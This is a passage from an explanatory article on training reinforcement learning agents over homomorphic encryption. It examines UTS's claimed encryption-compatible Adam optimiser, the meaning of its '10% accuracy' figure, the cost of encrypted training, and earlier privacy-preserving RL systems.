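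The server can avoid making that choice by sending all the scores to the user. However, Q-learning and DQN also need a maximum for every training update. *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption* (Suh and Tanaka, 2025) identifies this step as a key obstacle to running standard RL methods on encrypted data. The user can decrypt the values, find the maximum and send it back encrypted, but the user's computer then has to stay online and take part in training. A learning rule that does not need a maximum avoids this requirement.

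## The Adam optimiser and the inverse square root

Adam can be as hard to run on encrypted data as the search for the best action, because it divides by a square root every time it updates a parameter.

### How Adam updates a parameter

Adam, short for adaptive moment estimation, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the update in five lines. Here g is the latest gradient for a parameter w, and t is the number of updates so far, including this one:

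m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

new w = w − α × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The usual settings are 0.001 for the learning rate α, 0.9 for β₁ and 0.999 for β₂, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand. The constant ε (epsilon), usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), a paper on private training, describes Adam as the default optimiser in deep learning and says these settings work reliably across many models and datasets, although Adam can diverge on some simple problems.

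Both averages start at 0, which makes them too small at first. After one update, m is a tenth of g, and v is a thousandth of g². The third and fourth lines correct this bias. Without them, the first step would be about 3.2 times as long.

The table shows the calculation of the first update for two parameters, with gradients of 0.1 and 10. It leaves out ε, which is too small to matter here.

| | Gradient 0.1 | Gradient 10 |
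|---|---|---|
| m | 0.01 | 1 |
| v | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| m̂ | 0.1 | 10 |
| v̂ | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1/√v̂ | 10 | 0.1 |
| Step: α × m̂ × 1/√v̂ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Adam's steps for both parameters equal the learning rate. Gradient descent with the same learning rate would take steps of 0.0001 and 0.01, so a learning rate that suited one parameter would be far too small or too large for the other. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 would not change Adam's steps, because m̂ and √v̂ would both grow a hundredfold. This scaling is especially useful on encrypted data, where the trainer cannot look at the gradients and adjust the learning rate.

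Adam's steps shrink when successive gradients disagree. If the first parameter's next gradient is −0.1, m̂ becomes about −0.005 while √v̂ stays at 0.1, so the second step is a nineteenth as long as the first. Kingma and Ba compare m̂/√v̂ to a signal-to-noise ratio. m̂/√v̂ usually approaches 0 near a good solution, so the steps become shorter without a change to the learning rate.

### Why the input range is a problem

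The first four lines of the update suit CKKS because their only multiplications are one squaring and products with numbers the server knows. These include the bias corrections, which depend only on how many updates the server has made. The server still has to refresh m and v from time to time. The last line is harder because it needs 1/√v̂, which is not a polynomial.

In the example, v̂ is 0.01 for one parameter and 100 for the other. The gradients differ by a factor of 100, but squaring them makes the inputs to the inverse square root differ by a factor of 10,000. The server cannot tell the two inputs apart, so it needs one polynomial that works for both.

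The function 1/√x is very steep near 0 and almost flat for large x, so it is hard to approximate with a low-degree polynomial. The best straight line between 0.01 and 100 is wrong by up to 4.6. At 100 it gives about −4.5 instead of 0.1, so the parameter with the large gradient would move about 45 times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

For a given accuracy, the polynomial's degree has to grow roughly in proportion to the ratio between the largest and smallest gradients. A ratio of 100 requires a degree in the hundreds.

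### Newton's method and its starting point

Another way to calculate an inverse square root is Newton's method, which repeatedly improves an estimate y of 1/√x:

new y = y × (3 − x × y²) / 2

This uses only addition and multiplication, but it needs a good starting estimate. For x = 100, where the answer is 0.1, starting at 0.08 gives 0.0944, 0.0995 and 0.1000, while starting at 1 gives −48.5 and then about 5.7 million.

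The starting guess that worked for x = 100 is poor for x = 0.01, where the answer is 10. The estimate grows by at most half in each round and takes 14 rounds to reach 9.96. Each round uses two levels, so the 14 rounds need 28, but a refreshed ciphertext typically has about ten.

In *PP-STAT*, Choi (2025) compared three ways of choosing the starting estimate for the inverse square root of inputs between 0.001 and 100. Each test calculated 32,768 inverse square roots at once on a single processor thread.

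| Starting estimate | Bootstraps | Average relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 5 | 0.53% | 225 s |
| One of two straight lines, selected by an approximate comparison | 6 | 0.037% | 273 s |
| A high-degree polynomial | 2 | 0.005% | 95 s |

Newton's method took 21 rounds starting from the fixed number but only six from the polynomial. Most of the running time went on bootstrapping. Each bootstrap took about 43 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a multiplication.

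The best combination of polynomial degree and rounds of Newton's method depends on the hardware. In *HE-DAP*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Choi's method on a graphics processor, where bootstrapping took only 81 milliseconds but the degree-510 polynomial, which uses nine levels, took 481. When bootstrapping is this fast relative to the polynomial, a lower degree with more rounds of Newton's method can be faster. By choosing the settings for each system, Park and colleagues made the calculation up to 2.35 times as fast.

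Some applications also work with a crude approximation. *HEFT* (2022), a paper on combining encrypted face and fingerprint data, reports a matching score of 0.998 out of 1 with an accurate but deep iterative method. Replacing that method with a polynomial of degree 2 lowered the score to 0.929, but using the same polynomial during training raised it to 0.993. Adam can tolerate some error too, because an error of 10% only makes a step 10% longer or shorter, as long as the approximation stays positive.

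### Simpler optimisers

Many researchers who train on encrypted data avoid the inverse square root by choosing a different optimiser, as the UTS team did in 2024 with simple gradient descent. *Quadratic Gradient* (2022), which covers logistic regression, a simpler model than a neural network, describes Adam as often impractical under HE. Its method uses a form of momentum instead, and the data owner calculates the one difficult inversion before encrypting the data. In *ReBoot* (2025), Pirillo and Colombo also chose momentum to train neural networks with several layers, because they considered most optimisers like Adam incompatible with HE.

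Momentum updates each parameter using a running average of past gradients, much like Adam's m, but does not divide that average by anything. It smooths out gradients that vary from step to step, but a parameter with gradients 100 times as large still moves 100 times as far.

How much this matters depends on the task. When Kingma and Ba trained a logistic regression model on images of handwritten digits, Adam and momentum learned about equally fast. Adam was much faster on film reviews, where each review contains few of the 10,000 vocabulary words, so most gradients are 0. It also often did better on neural networks with several layers. In its statement, UTS does not compare its optimiser with momentum, so readers cannot tell how much its DRL agent gained from using a form of Adam.

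### Adam on encrypted and secret-shared data

Researchers had run a version of Adam on encrypted data before the UTS announcement. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, used one to fine-tune a small language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. They started from AdamW, a variant that also shrinks each parameter slightly at every update, and changed its last line:

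standard: m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

modified: m̂ / √(v̂ + ε)

The standard version of Adam requires a square root followed by a division, while the modified version requires only an inverse square root, whose input is never smaller than ε. Rho and colleagues also raised ε from 10⁻¹² in their unencrypted training to between 0.0002 and 0.4, depending on the task. They could then approximate the inverse square root for inputs between 0.0005 and 1 with a polynomial of degree 127 and three rounds of Newton's method.

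A large ε makes Adam behave more like gradient descent. In the earlier example, with ε at 0.4, the first step for the parameter with a gradient of 0.1 would be 0.00016 instead of 0.001, while the step for the gradient of 10 would hardly change. With ε at 0.0002, both steps would stay close to 0.001. Rho and colleagues chose their settings by experimenting on plaintext first, which an outside party with only ciphertexts could not do.

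Across six language tasks, their encrypted model scored an average of 0.662, compared with 0.677 for the same design trained without encryption. The encrypted system also approximated several other functions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the optimiser alone.

The optimiser's running time depended on how many parameters the researchers trained. When they updated the whole model, the parameters filled 368 ciphertexts and the optimiser took 253 of the 424 seconds. They then used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The additional parameters filled only 15 ciphertexts, and the optimiser's time fell to about 10 seconds. In both cases the optimiser took roughly 0.7 seconds per ciphertext.

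In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same optimiser with LoRA in a faster system. Training on a batch of 16 texts took 650.6 seconds on one graphics processor, of which the optimiser took 19.9 seconds, or 3%. The inverse square root can therefore take a small share of the training time when few parameters change, but it may take the largest share when all of them do.

An older approach runs Adam unmodified but needs more than one server. In *Adam in Private* (2021), Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues used secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. The data owner splits each number into random shares and distributes them among three servers. No single server can reconstruct the number, but any two could by combining their shares.

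These servers can also calculate with shares of a number's individual bits. This lets them scale each input separately to between 0.5 and 1 without learning its value. For example, 0.01 is 0.64 × 2⁻⁶. The inverse square root of 0.64 is 1.25, and multiplying that by 2³ gives 10, the inverse square root of 0.01. Between 0.5 and 1, the inverse square root varies only from 1 to about 1.41, so Newton's method needs few rounds. A server using CKKS has no direct access to the bits and cannot scale each number this way.

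Attrapadung and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 95.64% accuracy in 117 seconds. Ordinary training reached the same accuracy, and the private version took less than six times as long. However, the servers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, and the data stays private only if no two of them collude. The workflow UTS describes has a single outside party.

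### What UTS says it changed

UTS calls its version an "HE-compatible Adam optimiser". It says the team redesigned the algorithm to avoid high-degree polynomial approximations of inverse square roots on encrypted data, and maximised the agent's learning efficiency. UTS also says that functions such as inverse square roots "typically break under homomorphic encryption". Rho, Zhang and their colleagues have shown that a server can compute them, though this sometimes takes a lot of computation.

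The statement does not give the new update formula, which is what a reader would most need to judge the redesign. With the formula, a reader could repeat the example above and check whether gradients of 0.1 and 10 still produce equal steps. If they do not, the optimiser has lost at least part of Adam's advantage over momentum. The reader could also work out the multiplicative depth of each update and whether the server can complete it without the user's help. A reader would also need to know the range of gradients for which the optimiser works and what happens when a gradient falls outside it.

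Measuring how the redesigned optimiser affects learning would require comparing it with standard Adam and momentum on the same tasks, without encryption. UTS's 10% figure may combine losses from the new optimiser with losses from encryption and other approximations. If the redesigned optimiser learns less well even on unencrypted data, more precise encrypted arithmetic will not correct that.

The time saved depends partly on the size of the network. At the speed Rho and colleagues measured, removing the inverse square root entirely would save at most about four minutes per update for their full model. The UTS team's 2024 network has 1,317 parameters, which would fit in a single ciphertext of the size Rho and colleagues used, so the saving on the same hardware would be less than a second per update.

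## Accuracy and cost of training on encrypted data

UTS gives one measurement of its system. It says that in early results, the encrypted DRL agent performs "within 10% accuracy" of standard, unencrypted techniques.

### What the 10% could mean

Accuracy usually means the share of answers a program gets right. An RL agent has no list of correct answers to be checked against, so researchers normally score it by the reward it collects. UTS does not explain how it converted rewards into an accuracy figure, and the possible methods give very different results.

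Suppose an ordinary agent scores 200 on a task where the maximum is 500 and an agent that acts at random scores 150. The table shows the lowest score the encrypted agent could get under each of three readings of the claim.

| What the 10% is a share of | Lowest score for the encrypted agent |
|---|---|
| The ordinary agent's score | 180 |
| The maximum score (percentage points) | 150 |
| The ordinary agent's gain over random actions | 195 |

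If the encrypted agent scored 180, it would have gained only 30 points by learning, compared with the ordinary agent's 50. If it scored 150, it would have learned nothing, even though its score would be 30% of the maximum, only ten percentage points below the ordinary agent's 40%.

The percentage difference between two agents' scores also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. In the heating example, suppose the ordinary agent's rewards add up to −200 over a winter and the encrypted agent's to −220, a difference of 10%. If the designer had added a fixed bonus to every reward, worth 1,000 over the winter, the scores would be 800 and 780, a difference of 2.5%, even though the family's electricity bills with each agent would be the same as before.

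The figure could refer to the reward at the end of training or the average reward during training. An encrypted agent that learns slowly but catches up would do well on final reward but badly on average reward. The family would care about both, because it pays for electricity while the agent is still learning.

UTS does not specify the number of tasks either, and an average can include a much larger loss on one task. If the ordinary agent scores 200 on each of three tasks and the encrypted agent scores 198, 190 and 152, the encrypted average is 180, which is 10% lower, but the loss on the third task is 24%. A gap measured on a single pair of training runs may also be partly due to chance, because agents try random actions as they learn and two runs of the same program can end with different scores.

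UTS may also have meant accuracy literally, as the share of decisions on which the encrypted and unencrypted agents agree. Knowing that they agree on 90% of decisions would tell a reader little about the reward, because some wrong choices lose more reward than others. The can-collecting robot might miss one can if it chooses wrongly on a high battery, but on a low battery it might need a rescue and receive a reward of −3.

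### Accuracy in encrypted supervised learning

In supervised learning, where accuracy has its usual meaning, training on encrypted data has reduced it by much less than 10%. The UTS team's 2024 network lost less than 0.04 percentage points of accuracy, and the language model that Rho and colleagues fine-tuned lost about 2% of its average score.

ReBoot, the system in which Pirillo and Colombo used momentum instead of Adam, trains networks with several layers without the data owner's help. Ordinary training computes the gradient backwards from the output to the first layer, so each extra layer adds multiplications that must be done in sequence. ReBoot instead attaches a small classifier to every hidden layer. The classifier predicts the answer from that layer's output alone, and its error is used to train only that layer and the classifier. Data still passes forward through the whole network,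 but by Pirillo and Colombo's formula, the shorter backward pass saves three levels in a network with three hidden layers and would save 22 in a network with ten.

The researchers also replaced ReLU with the polynomial z² + z and chose a squared-error loss, whose gradient needs only a subtraction. One update uses 8 levels with one hidden layer, 11 with two and 13 with three. After every update, the server refreshes the parameters and their momentum by bootstrapping, which takes another 16 levels.

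Pirillo and Colombo tested ReBoot on ten public datasets, five of small images and five of tabular data, each with 50 to 60,000 training records. On six of these datasets, they compared it with ordinary networks of the same size, which used ReLU, a standard loss and normal gradients. The table gives the percentage of test records each network classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | ReBoot, one hidden layer | Ordinary, one hidden layer | ReBoot, three hidden layers | Ordinary, three hidden layers |
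|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.61 | 94.58 | 96.77 | 95.03 |
| Clothing | 85.12 | 85.09 | 86.64 | 86.25 |
| Japanese characters | 76.60 | 79.41 | 83.83 | 82.07 |
| Breast cancer | 99.03 | 98.95 | 99.03 | 98.74 |
| Heart disease | 87.06 | 87.62 | 93.25 | 94.13 |
| Printed letters | 73.08 | 75.06 | 90.66 | 89.27 |

The largest loss is 2.81 percentage points, on Japanese characters. Pirillo and Colombo ran these tests with ReBoot's algorithm on plaintext because encrypted training is so slow. They had first trained the smallest network on handwritten digits both with and without encryption, three times each, and found that the training accuracy matched. The encrypted parameters lost precision at the first bootstrapping and then stayed stable. The table therefore shows the accuracy lost by redesigning the network and learning rule, and only the comparison on handwritten digits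 measures the effect of encryption.

ReBoot was also more accurate than earlier encrypted systems, but this was partly because it used wider networks. On a dataset of penguin species, an earlier system reached 92.20% with a tiny network. ReBoot reached 81.18% with the same network and 99.03% with a wider one. The extra width added almost no time, since one CKKS operation acts on thousands of numbers at once.

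Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, repeated some of ReBoot's plaintext tests with new code. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 95.00%, close to the published result. On breast cancer data, the network finished training at 96.40%, well below ReBoot's 99.03%. Mihara could match the published figure only by choosing the point in training that gave the best result on the test records, a method that makes a network look more accurate than it would be on new data.

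Mihara then trained a network of 6,832 parameters entirely on encrypted data, making ten passes over 4,800 images of digits. The network reached 90.35% accuracy, against 90.41% with the same training on plaintext, a difference of six images in 10,000. Although this was a single run on an easy task, it is stronger evidence than ReBoot's table that encryption itself need not reduce accuracy.

HE-SecureNet, a system by Schneider, Wang and Yalame (2025), trains convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and can handle ReLU. On breast cancer data, they report training 5.2 times as fast as two existing software packages, with "33% higher accuracy". This accuracy figure is as ambiguous as UTS's, because if the other packages reached 60%, HE-SecureNet could have reached about 80% or 93%. The figure also compares encrypted systems with one another, so it does not measure how much accuracy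 is lost through encryption. On handwritten digits, HE-SecureNet was twice as fast as Glyph, a 2020 system whose security settings Pirillo and Colombo consider too weak.

Zhou and colleagues at the University of Maryland trained single-layer models on encrypted data, for example to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8. They also added random noise during training so that the finished model would reveal little about any one record. Their method lowered accuracy by at most 1.82% compared with standard training on unencrypted data with the same kind of noise.

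A loss close to 10% would be large by the standards of these experiments, but an RL agent is harder to train accurately than a classifier. A classifier is right whenever the correct class gets the highest score, so a small error in the scores rarely matters. A small error that changes an agent's action also changes the next state, and therefore the data the agent learns from.

### How long one update takes

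On a workstation with two server processors, Pirillo and Colombo measured about 190 seconds per update for a network with one hidden layer and 630 seconds for a network with two. Bootstrapping took up to 86% of the time. Memory use peaked at 76 GB for the smallest network and 214 GB for the largest, although the largest encrypted network took up only 360 MB once trained.

The next table sets a run of ReBoot's published code beside three other systems.

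| System | What it trained | Hardware | Records per update | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBoot, run by Mihara | Network with one hidden layer | Desktop processor | 48 | 171 s |
| Mihara | Similar network, smaller images | Same desktop processor | 48 | 142 s |
| Mihara | Same network and images | One RTX 4090 graphics processor | 48 | 2.7 s |
| Zhou and colleagues | Single-layer model | Server processor, 50 threads | 98 | 351 s |
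| Zhang and colleagues | Added parameters in a two-layer language model | One graphics processor | 16 | 651 s |

Only Mihara's two runs form a controlled comparison, because they used the same program, data and encryption settings. The graphics processor was about 50 times as fast per update and produced exactly the same parameters. The other rows differ in several ways. For example, Zhou and colleagues trained the simplest model in the table, but each update took twice as long as ReBoot's. They used a different processor and ciphertexts with twice as many coefficients.

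Security settings also affect the speed comparison, because stronger settings usually make every operation slower. Cryptographers usually aim for 128-bit security, which means the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations. Pirillo and Colombo chose their settings to meet this target, but Mihara estimates that an attack on ReBoot's published code would take about 2¹²¹·⁵ operations, roughly 90 times fewer. That is still far too many to carry out, but a fair speed test would have to set both systems to the same security level.

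Speed-ups also depend on the setting. In *Advancing Practical Privacy for Machine Learning*, the University of Maryland says Zhou's method makes training up to 15 times faster. Zhou and colleagues measured this best case on credit records, with ten processor threads and the larger ciphertexts. The speed-up was about fivefold with 50 threads and three- to fourfold with smaller ciphertexts. The university also says that encrypted training still needs much more computation than ordinary training and that the team has not yet extended the method to deep networks.

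General estimates of encryption's overhead vary even more. Boddeti puts FHE at 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, 2026) describes experiments in which encryption added only about 30% to the computation. Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel divided about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals, each of which trained on its own data without encryption and encrypted only the updates it shared. When the hospitals held different kinds of measurements for the same patients, the overhead rose to about 450%, and in the most complicated arrangement it reached 1,200%, or 13 times the original computation. The UTS system has to learn from ciphertexts, so its overhead can't be estimated from the 30% figure.

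### Why reinforcement learning adds to the cost

An RL agent may need far more updates than these small classifiers. Mihara's ten passes through the images required 1,000 updates, which took 49 minutes on the graphics processor. If an agent needed a million updates of the same size, training would take 34 days. At ReBoot's 190 seconds per update, a million updates would take six years. These are not estimates for the UTS system.

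The agent also has to choose an action at every step, and the environment may change before it does. The family's heat pump needs a decision every 15 minutes, which leaves enough time for even the slowest update in the table. But a self-driving car travelling at 100 km/h would cover 75 metres if it waited 2.7 seconds for a decision.

Making a decision takes less computation than updating the network, because the server only has to run the network forwards. The server can also send each decision before updating, or leave the updates until night, but an agent that learns less often may take more days to become useful.

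Processing many records together lowers the average computing time per record but does not shorten the wait for a result. Mihara's 142-second update averages about three seconds per image because the server processes 48 images at once. A house produces only one state at a time, so the firm could not reduce the average time per decision in this way. A landlord with 48 similar houses could encrypt all their states under one key and have the server process them together. An ordinary scheme could not do this for 48 families with separate keys, because it cannot combine ciphertexts made with different keys.

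The user also has more to do than in supervised learning. A company using ReBoot can encrypt its data, go offline and decrypt the trained network days later. In the UTS workflow, the user takes part in every step, so a slow computer or internet connection on the user's side also slows the agent down.

### Graphics processors and special chips

Much of the recent progress in speed comes from better software for graphics processors (GPUs). *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that plans how to divide an encrypted calculation among several GPUs. The paper reports tests on BERT-Base, a language model that classifies text. An earlier system, THOR, took 602 seconds to process one encrypted input on an A100 GPU. *TurboFHE* reports running THOR's published algorithm in 24.6 seconds on one A100 and in 8.8 seconds on eight.

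Adding GPUs helps large models more than small ones. Eight H100 GPUs ran the language model Llama-3-8B 3.7 times as fast as one, but they ran a single bootstrapping operation only 1.6 times as fast (11.5 milliseconds instead of 18.8). On the cheaper RTX 4090, extra GPUs didn't speed up that operation. The GPUs have to exchange data during the operation, which takes up much of the time they save. A small agent whose parameters fit into a few ciphertexts would probably gain little from a second GPU.

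Engineers have also designed chips specifically for FHE. *LibFHE* (2026), which presents a Python library for running CKKS on GPUs, cites F1, BTS, ARK and SHARP, among others. *FHECore* (2026) instead proposes changes to the GPU itself. Boddeti calls special hardware the missing piece for encrypted AI, but You and colleagues prefer ordinary GPUs because anyone can buy and program them, while a special chip has to be manufactured first.

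### The generative AI remark

Diep N. Nguyen says in the UTS statement that the work "could be a cornerstone for the next generation of AI, including Generative AI". Developers use RL to adjust language models after their main training. The model writes an answer, a rating of the answer serves as the reward, and an update to the model makes highly rated answers more likely. To do this on encrypted data, a server would have to run the model, generate text and change the parameters, all under encryption.

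Researchers have made more progress in running models on encrypted data than in training them. Fan, Chen et al. (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, took 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU to pass a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and is small by current standards. With a different method, You et al. needed 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. These systems encrypt only the user's text. Training on encrypted data would also encrypt the changes to the model's parameters, so the multiplications would require more computation.

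After processing a prompt, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In many systems the user has to decrypt every token and send it back. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server. They used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with less than a fiftieth of Llama-3-8B's parameters. On one H100, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and generating each token took 544 seconds, so an answer of 100 tokens would take more than 16 hours.

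Choosing a token is similar to choosing an action because the server has to find the highest of many encrypted scores. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.5 seconds for this step in Llama-3-8B, which chooses among 128,256 tokens. Each of the model's 32 layers takes about 24 seconds, mostly to multiply the encrypted text by the model's parameters. Finding the highest score is therefore a small part of the total time in a model of this size, though it could be a much larger part in a small agent.

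Fine-tuning has not reached the same scale. The language model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on encrypted data has only two layers. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) worked with Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*. In their method, the data owner directs the training and does part of the calculation, while remote computers do the heavy multiplications with the model's original parameters.

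Reinforcement learning would require computation for both generating text and training. Suppose a developer wanted 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each from GPT-2 small for a few training updates. At Kanpak and Unat's speed, one GPU would need almost two years to generate them. A hundred GPUs could do it in about a week, because the answers do not depend on one another. After the first update, some of the model's parameters would be encrypted, so the next round of answers would take longer.

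These times are falling quickly. Kanpak and Unat reduced the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544 by optimising their own system, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their model eight times as fast as earlier work. Further gains of this size would make Nguyen's remark about the future more plausible. But a faster Adam optimiser would save little time in a system like Zhang and colleagues', where the optimiser takes only 3% of the training time.

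## Earlier reinforcement learning on encrypted data, and the claim to be first

The claim that the UTS system is a world first has circulated in two versions. UTS limits the claim to FHE, calling the system the first DRL system to use FHE and, later in the same statement, a "world-first privacy-preserving framework for DRL using FHE". El.kz, citing Xinhua, put a comma before "using", which made the use of FHE an added detail about "the world's first privacy-preserving framework for deep reinforcement learning". That broader claim would mean that nobody had protected private data in DRL by any method before.

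UTS does not name any earlier systems in its statement, but researchers have combined RL with encryption since at least 2008. Most of them used tables of values rather than neural networks.

### Two data owners and one table

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Sakuma, Kobayashi and Wright considered organisations that want to learn from their combined records without showing them to each other. In one example, companies hold separate parts of customers' purchase histories and want to find the most profitable way to mail catalogues. In another, competing factories could pass jobs to each other at busy times, but none wants to reveal how much work it has waiting.

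Suppose the companies are a bookseller and a clothing retailer. The bookseller trains a Q-table on its own records, encrypts every entry with its public key and sends the table to the retailer. The retailer mails a catalogue, sees how the customer responds and updates the matching entry without being able to read it.

The encryption makes this update awkward. Sakuma and colleagues used a partially homomorphic scheme, which can add two ciphertexts or multiply a ciphertext by a known whole number. It cannot handle fractions such as a learning rate of 0.1, so the companies scale everything up. Take the can robot's update, in which the old entry was 2, the reward 1 and the next value 3. In thousandths, these become 2,000, 1,000 and 3,000. Multiplying the learning rate and discount factor by 100 as well gives a correction of:

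10 × 1,000 + 9 × 3,000 − 10 × 2,000 = 17,000

Dividing by 100 leaves 170, so the new entry is 2,170, or 2.17, as in the ordinary table.

The retailer cannot do that division on a ciphertext, so the two companies do it together with secure function evaluation, which lets parties calculate a result without revealing their inputs. The retailer first adds a random number to the encrypted 17,000. The bookseller decrypts the sum, which is meaningless without the random number, and the joint calculation gives each company a random share of the answer. The companies can find the maximum that Q-learning needs in the same way. They could run all of RL this way, but secure function evaluation is slow on large inputs, so Sakuma and colleagues used it only for the few steps that need it.

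The factories need a different arrangement because each one sees only part of the state at every step. They use a public key, and each holds part of the matching secret key, so neither can decrypt anything alone.

If everyone follows the procedure, the parties end up with the policy they would have learned from pooled data, apart from a small rounding error. They learn nothing else about each other's records. However, the data owners do all the computing themselves and have to exchange messages throughout. There is no outside trainer, as there is in the UTS workflow, and no neural network. (The paper does use the abbreviation "DRL", but for distributed reinforcement learning.)

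### Moving the table to the cloud

Later researchers moved the computation to a cloud service. In *Privacy-preserving reinforcement learning design for patient-centric dynamic treatment regimes* (2019), Liu, Deng and colleagues applied cryptography to Q-learning for medical treatments that change with the patient's condition. They proved that their system, Preyer, does not leak sensitive information to unauthorised parties.

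Park, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption in Cloud Computing Infrastructures*, used FHE, with security based on the same kind of noisy equations as CKKS. Users send the cloud only ciphertexts, much as in the UTS workflow. The researchers evaluated the framework in several cloud-service scenarios, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the cloud trained a neural network.

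Two aerospace engineers, Suh and Tanaka, ran the most detailed early experiments. Their 2020 paper, *SARSA(0) Reinforcement Learning over Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, distinguishes between using a cloud to apply a finished control rule to encrypted readings and using it to work out the rule itself. Suh and Tanaka took on the second job. They credit a 2016 paper co-written by Miran Kim, now a member of the UTS team, with showing that FHE was feasible for the first.

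Their main difficulty was finding the maximum in Q-learning on encrypted data. SARSA(0) doesn't need the maximum. It is named after what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state and next action. SARSA corrects an entry using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the best next value. If the can robot searches again after finding its can, the next value is 2 instead of 3. The new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the entry rises from 2 to 2.08. The calculation needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

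Suh and Tanaka tested this on a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The client, the computer that controls the cart, keeps a readable copy of the table and chooses its own actions. After 1,000 steps, it encrypts the old values, the rewards, the next values and the learning settings under CKKS. The cloud calculates all 1,000 corrections at once and returns them for the client to decrypt. The cloud never receives the states or actions, even in encrypted form, because they are needed only to look up entries in the table.

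The client learned to balance the pole, and encryption changed the values by at most 0.0063%. A batch took less than a tenth of a second, and the client spent about two-thirds of that time on encoding, encryption and decryption. Suh and Tanaka acknowledge that this burden makes cloud-based control less appealing. The experiment shows that the learning rule works on ciphertexts, but for a task this small the client would have been faster without the cloud. A thousand SARSA updates take a few thousand multiplications and additions, which any modern computer could finish faster than it could encrypt the inputs.

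They also considered that, when encrypted updates are slow, new data about a state may arrive while the cloud is still working on an earlier update for that state. Their method locks the state and discards the new data until the update is finished. They proved that the table still converges to the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action and gradually makes fewer random choices. A DRL system cannot use this method directly, because a network has no single entry to lock.

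In their next paper, presented in May 2021, Suh and Tanaka studied value iteration, which calculates action values from a model of the environment instead of from trial and error. The model gives the probability of each next state and the reward for reaching it. The client encrypts the model, the cloud calculates the values, and the client decrypts them and finds each maximum before the next round. If encryption adds an error of at most ε to each value per round, the final error is at most:

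ε / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 0.001 per round can therefore build up to no more than 0.01.

The same paper used a grid of 36 squares, with three traps and a goal, to test SARSA(0) and two other rules that learn from experience. Over tens of thousands of updates, the encryption error stayed at or below about 0.001, while the values rose above 100. Suh and Tanaka conceded that such small problems do not really need a cloud. They also called for a method that does not require the client to keep decrypting the values, because doing so is burdensome.

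### Learning without comparisons

By 2025 they had an answer to that problem, at least for very small tables. In *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka proposed avoiding comparisons by changing the problem the agent solves. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Encrypted Policy Synthesis* (2025), Suh, Jang and colleagues combined this idea with bootstrapping.

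The agent starts from a default policy, such as moving at random. It tries to minimize its costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. These include the ordinary cost of each action and a penalty for departing from the default, scaled by a constant, λ (lambda). With this penalty, the best policy is a set of probabilities, which the agent can calculate with a weighted sum instead of the minimum or maximum that ordinary RL needs.

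To make the sum linear, the method replaces the expected total cost V of each state with a "desirability":

z = exp(−V/λ)

The goal, where no cost remains, has a desirability of 1, and more costly states have values closer to 0. If each action always leads to the same next state, the desirability of state s is:

z(s) = sum over all actions of: default probability × exp(−cost/λ) × z(next state)

Consider a robot in a corridor with two squares and a charger at the right-hand end. By default it moves left or right with equal probability, and if it moves left from square 1 it hits a wall and stays there. Each move costs 1, and λ is also 1. The weight of every move is then ½ × exp(−1), or about 0.184, so the two desirabilities are:

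z₁ = 0.184 × (z₁ + z₂)

z₂ = 0.184 × (z₁ + 1)

If both values start at 1, the first round gives 0.368 for each, and the second gives 0.135 and 0.252. The values settle at 0.043 and 0.192. In the policy, the probability of each action is its share of the total. Moving right from square 2 contributes 0.184 of the 0.192, so the robot should do this 96% of the time.

If λ were 10, the penalty for departing from the default would be so large that the robot would move right from square 2 only 63% of the time. A designer who wants more decisive behaviour has to choose a smaller λ. The method also assumes a fixed next state, which rules out many real tasks. In the heating example, the same setting can lead to different room temperatures depending on the weather.

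Suh and colleagues had the client calculate the weights, encrypt them and send them to the cloud. The cloud repeated the sums for 50 rounds, bootstrapping the result after each round, without contacting the client. The client then decrypted the desirabilities and divided to turn them into probabilities. The client therefore did all the operations that CKKS handles badly, before encryption or after decryption.

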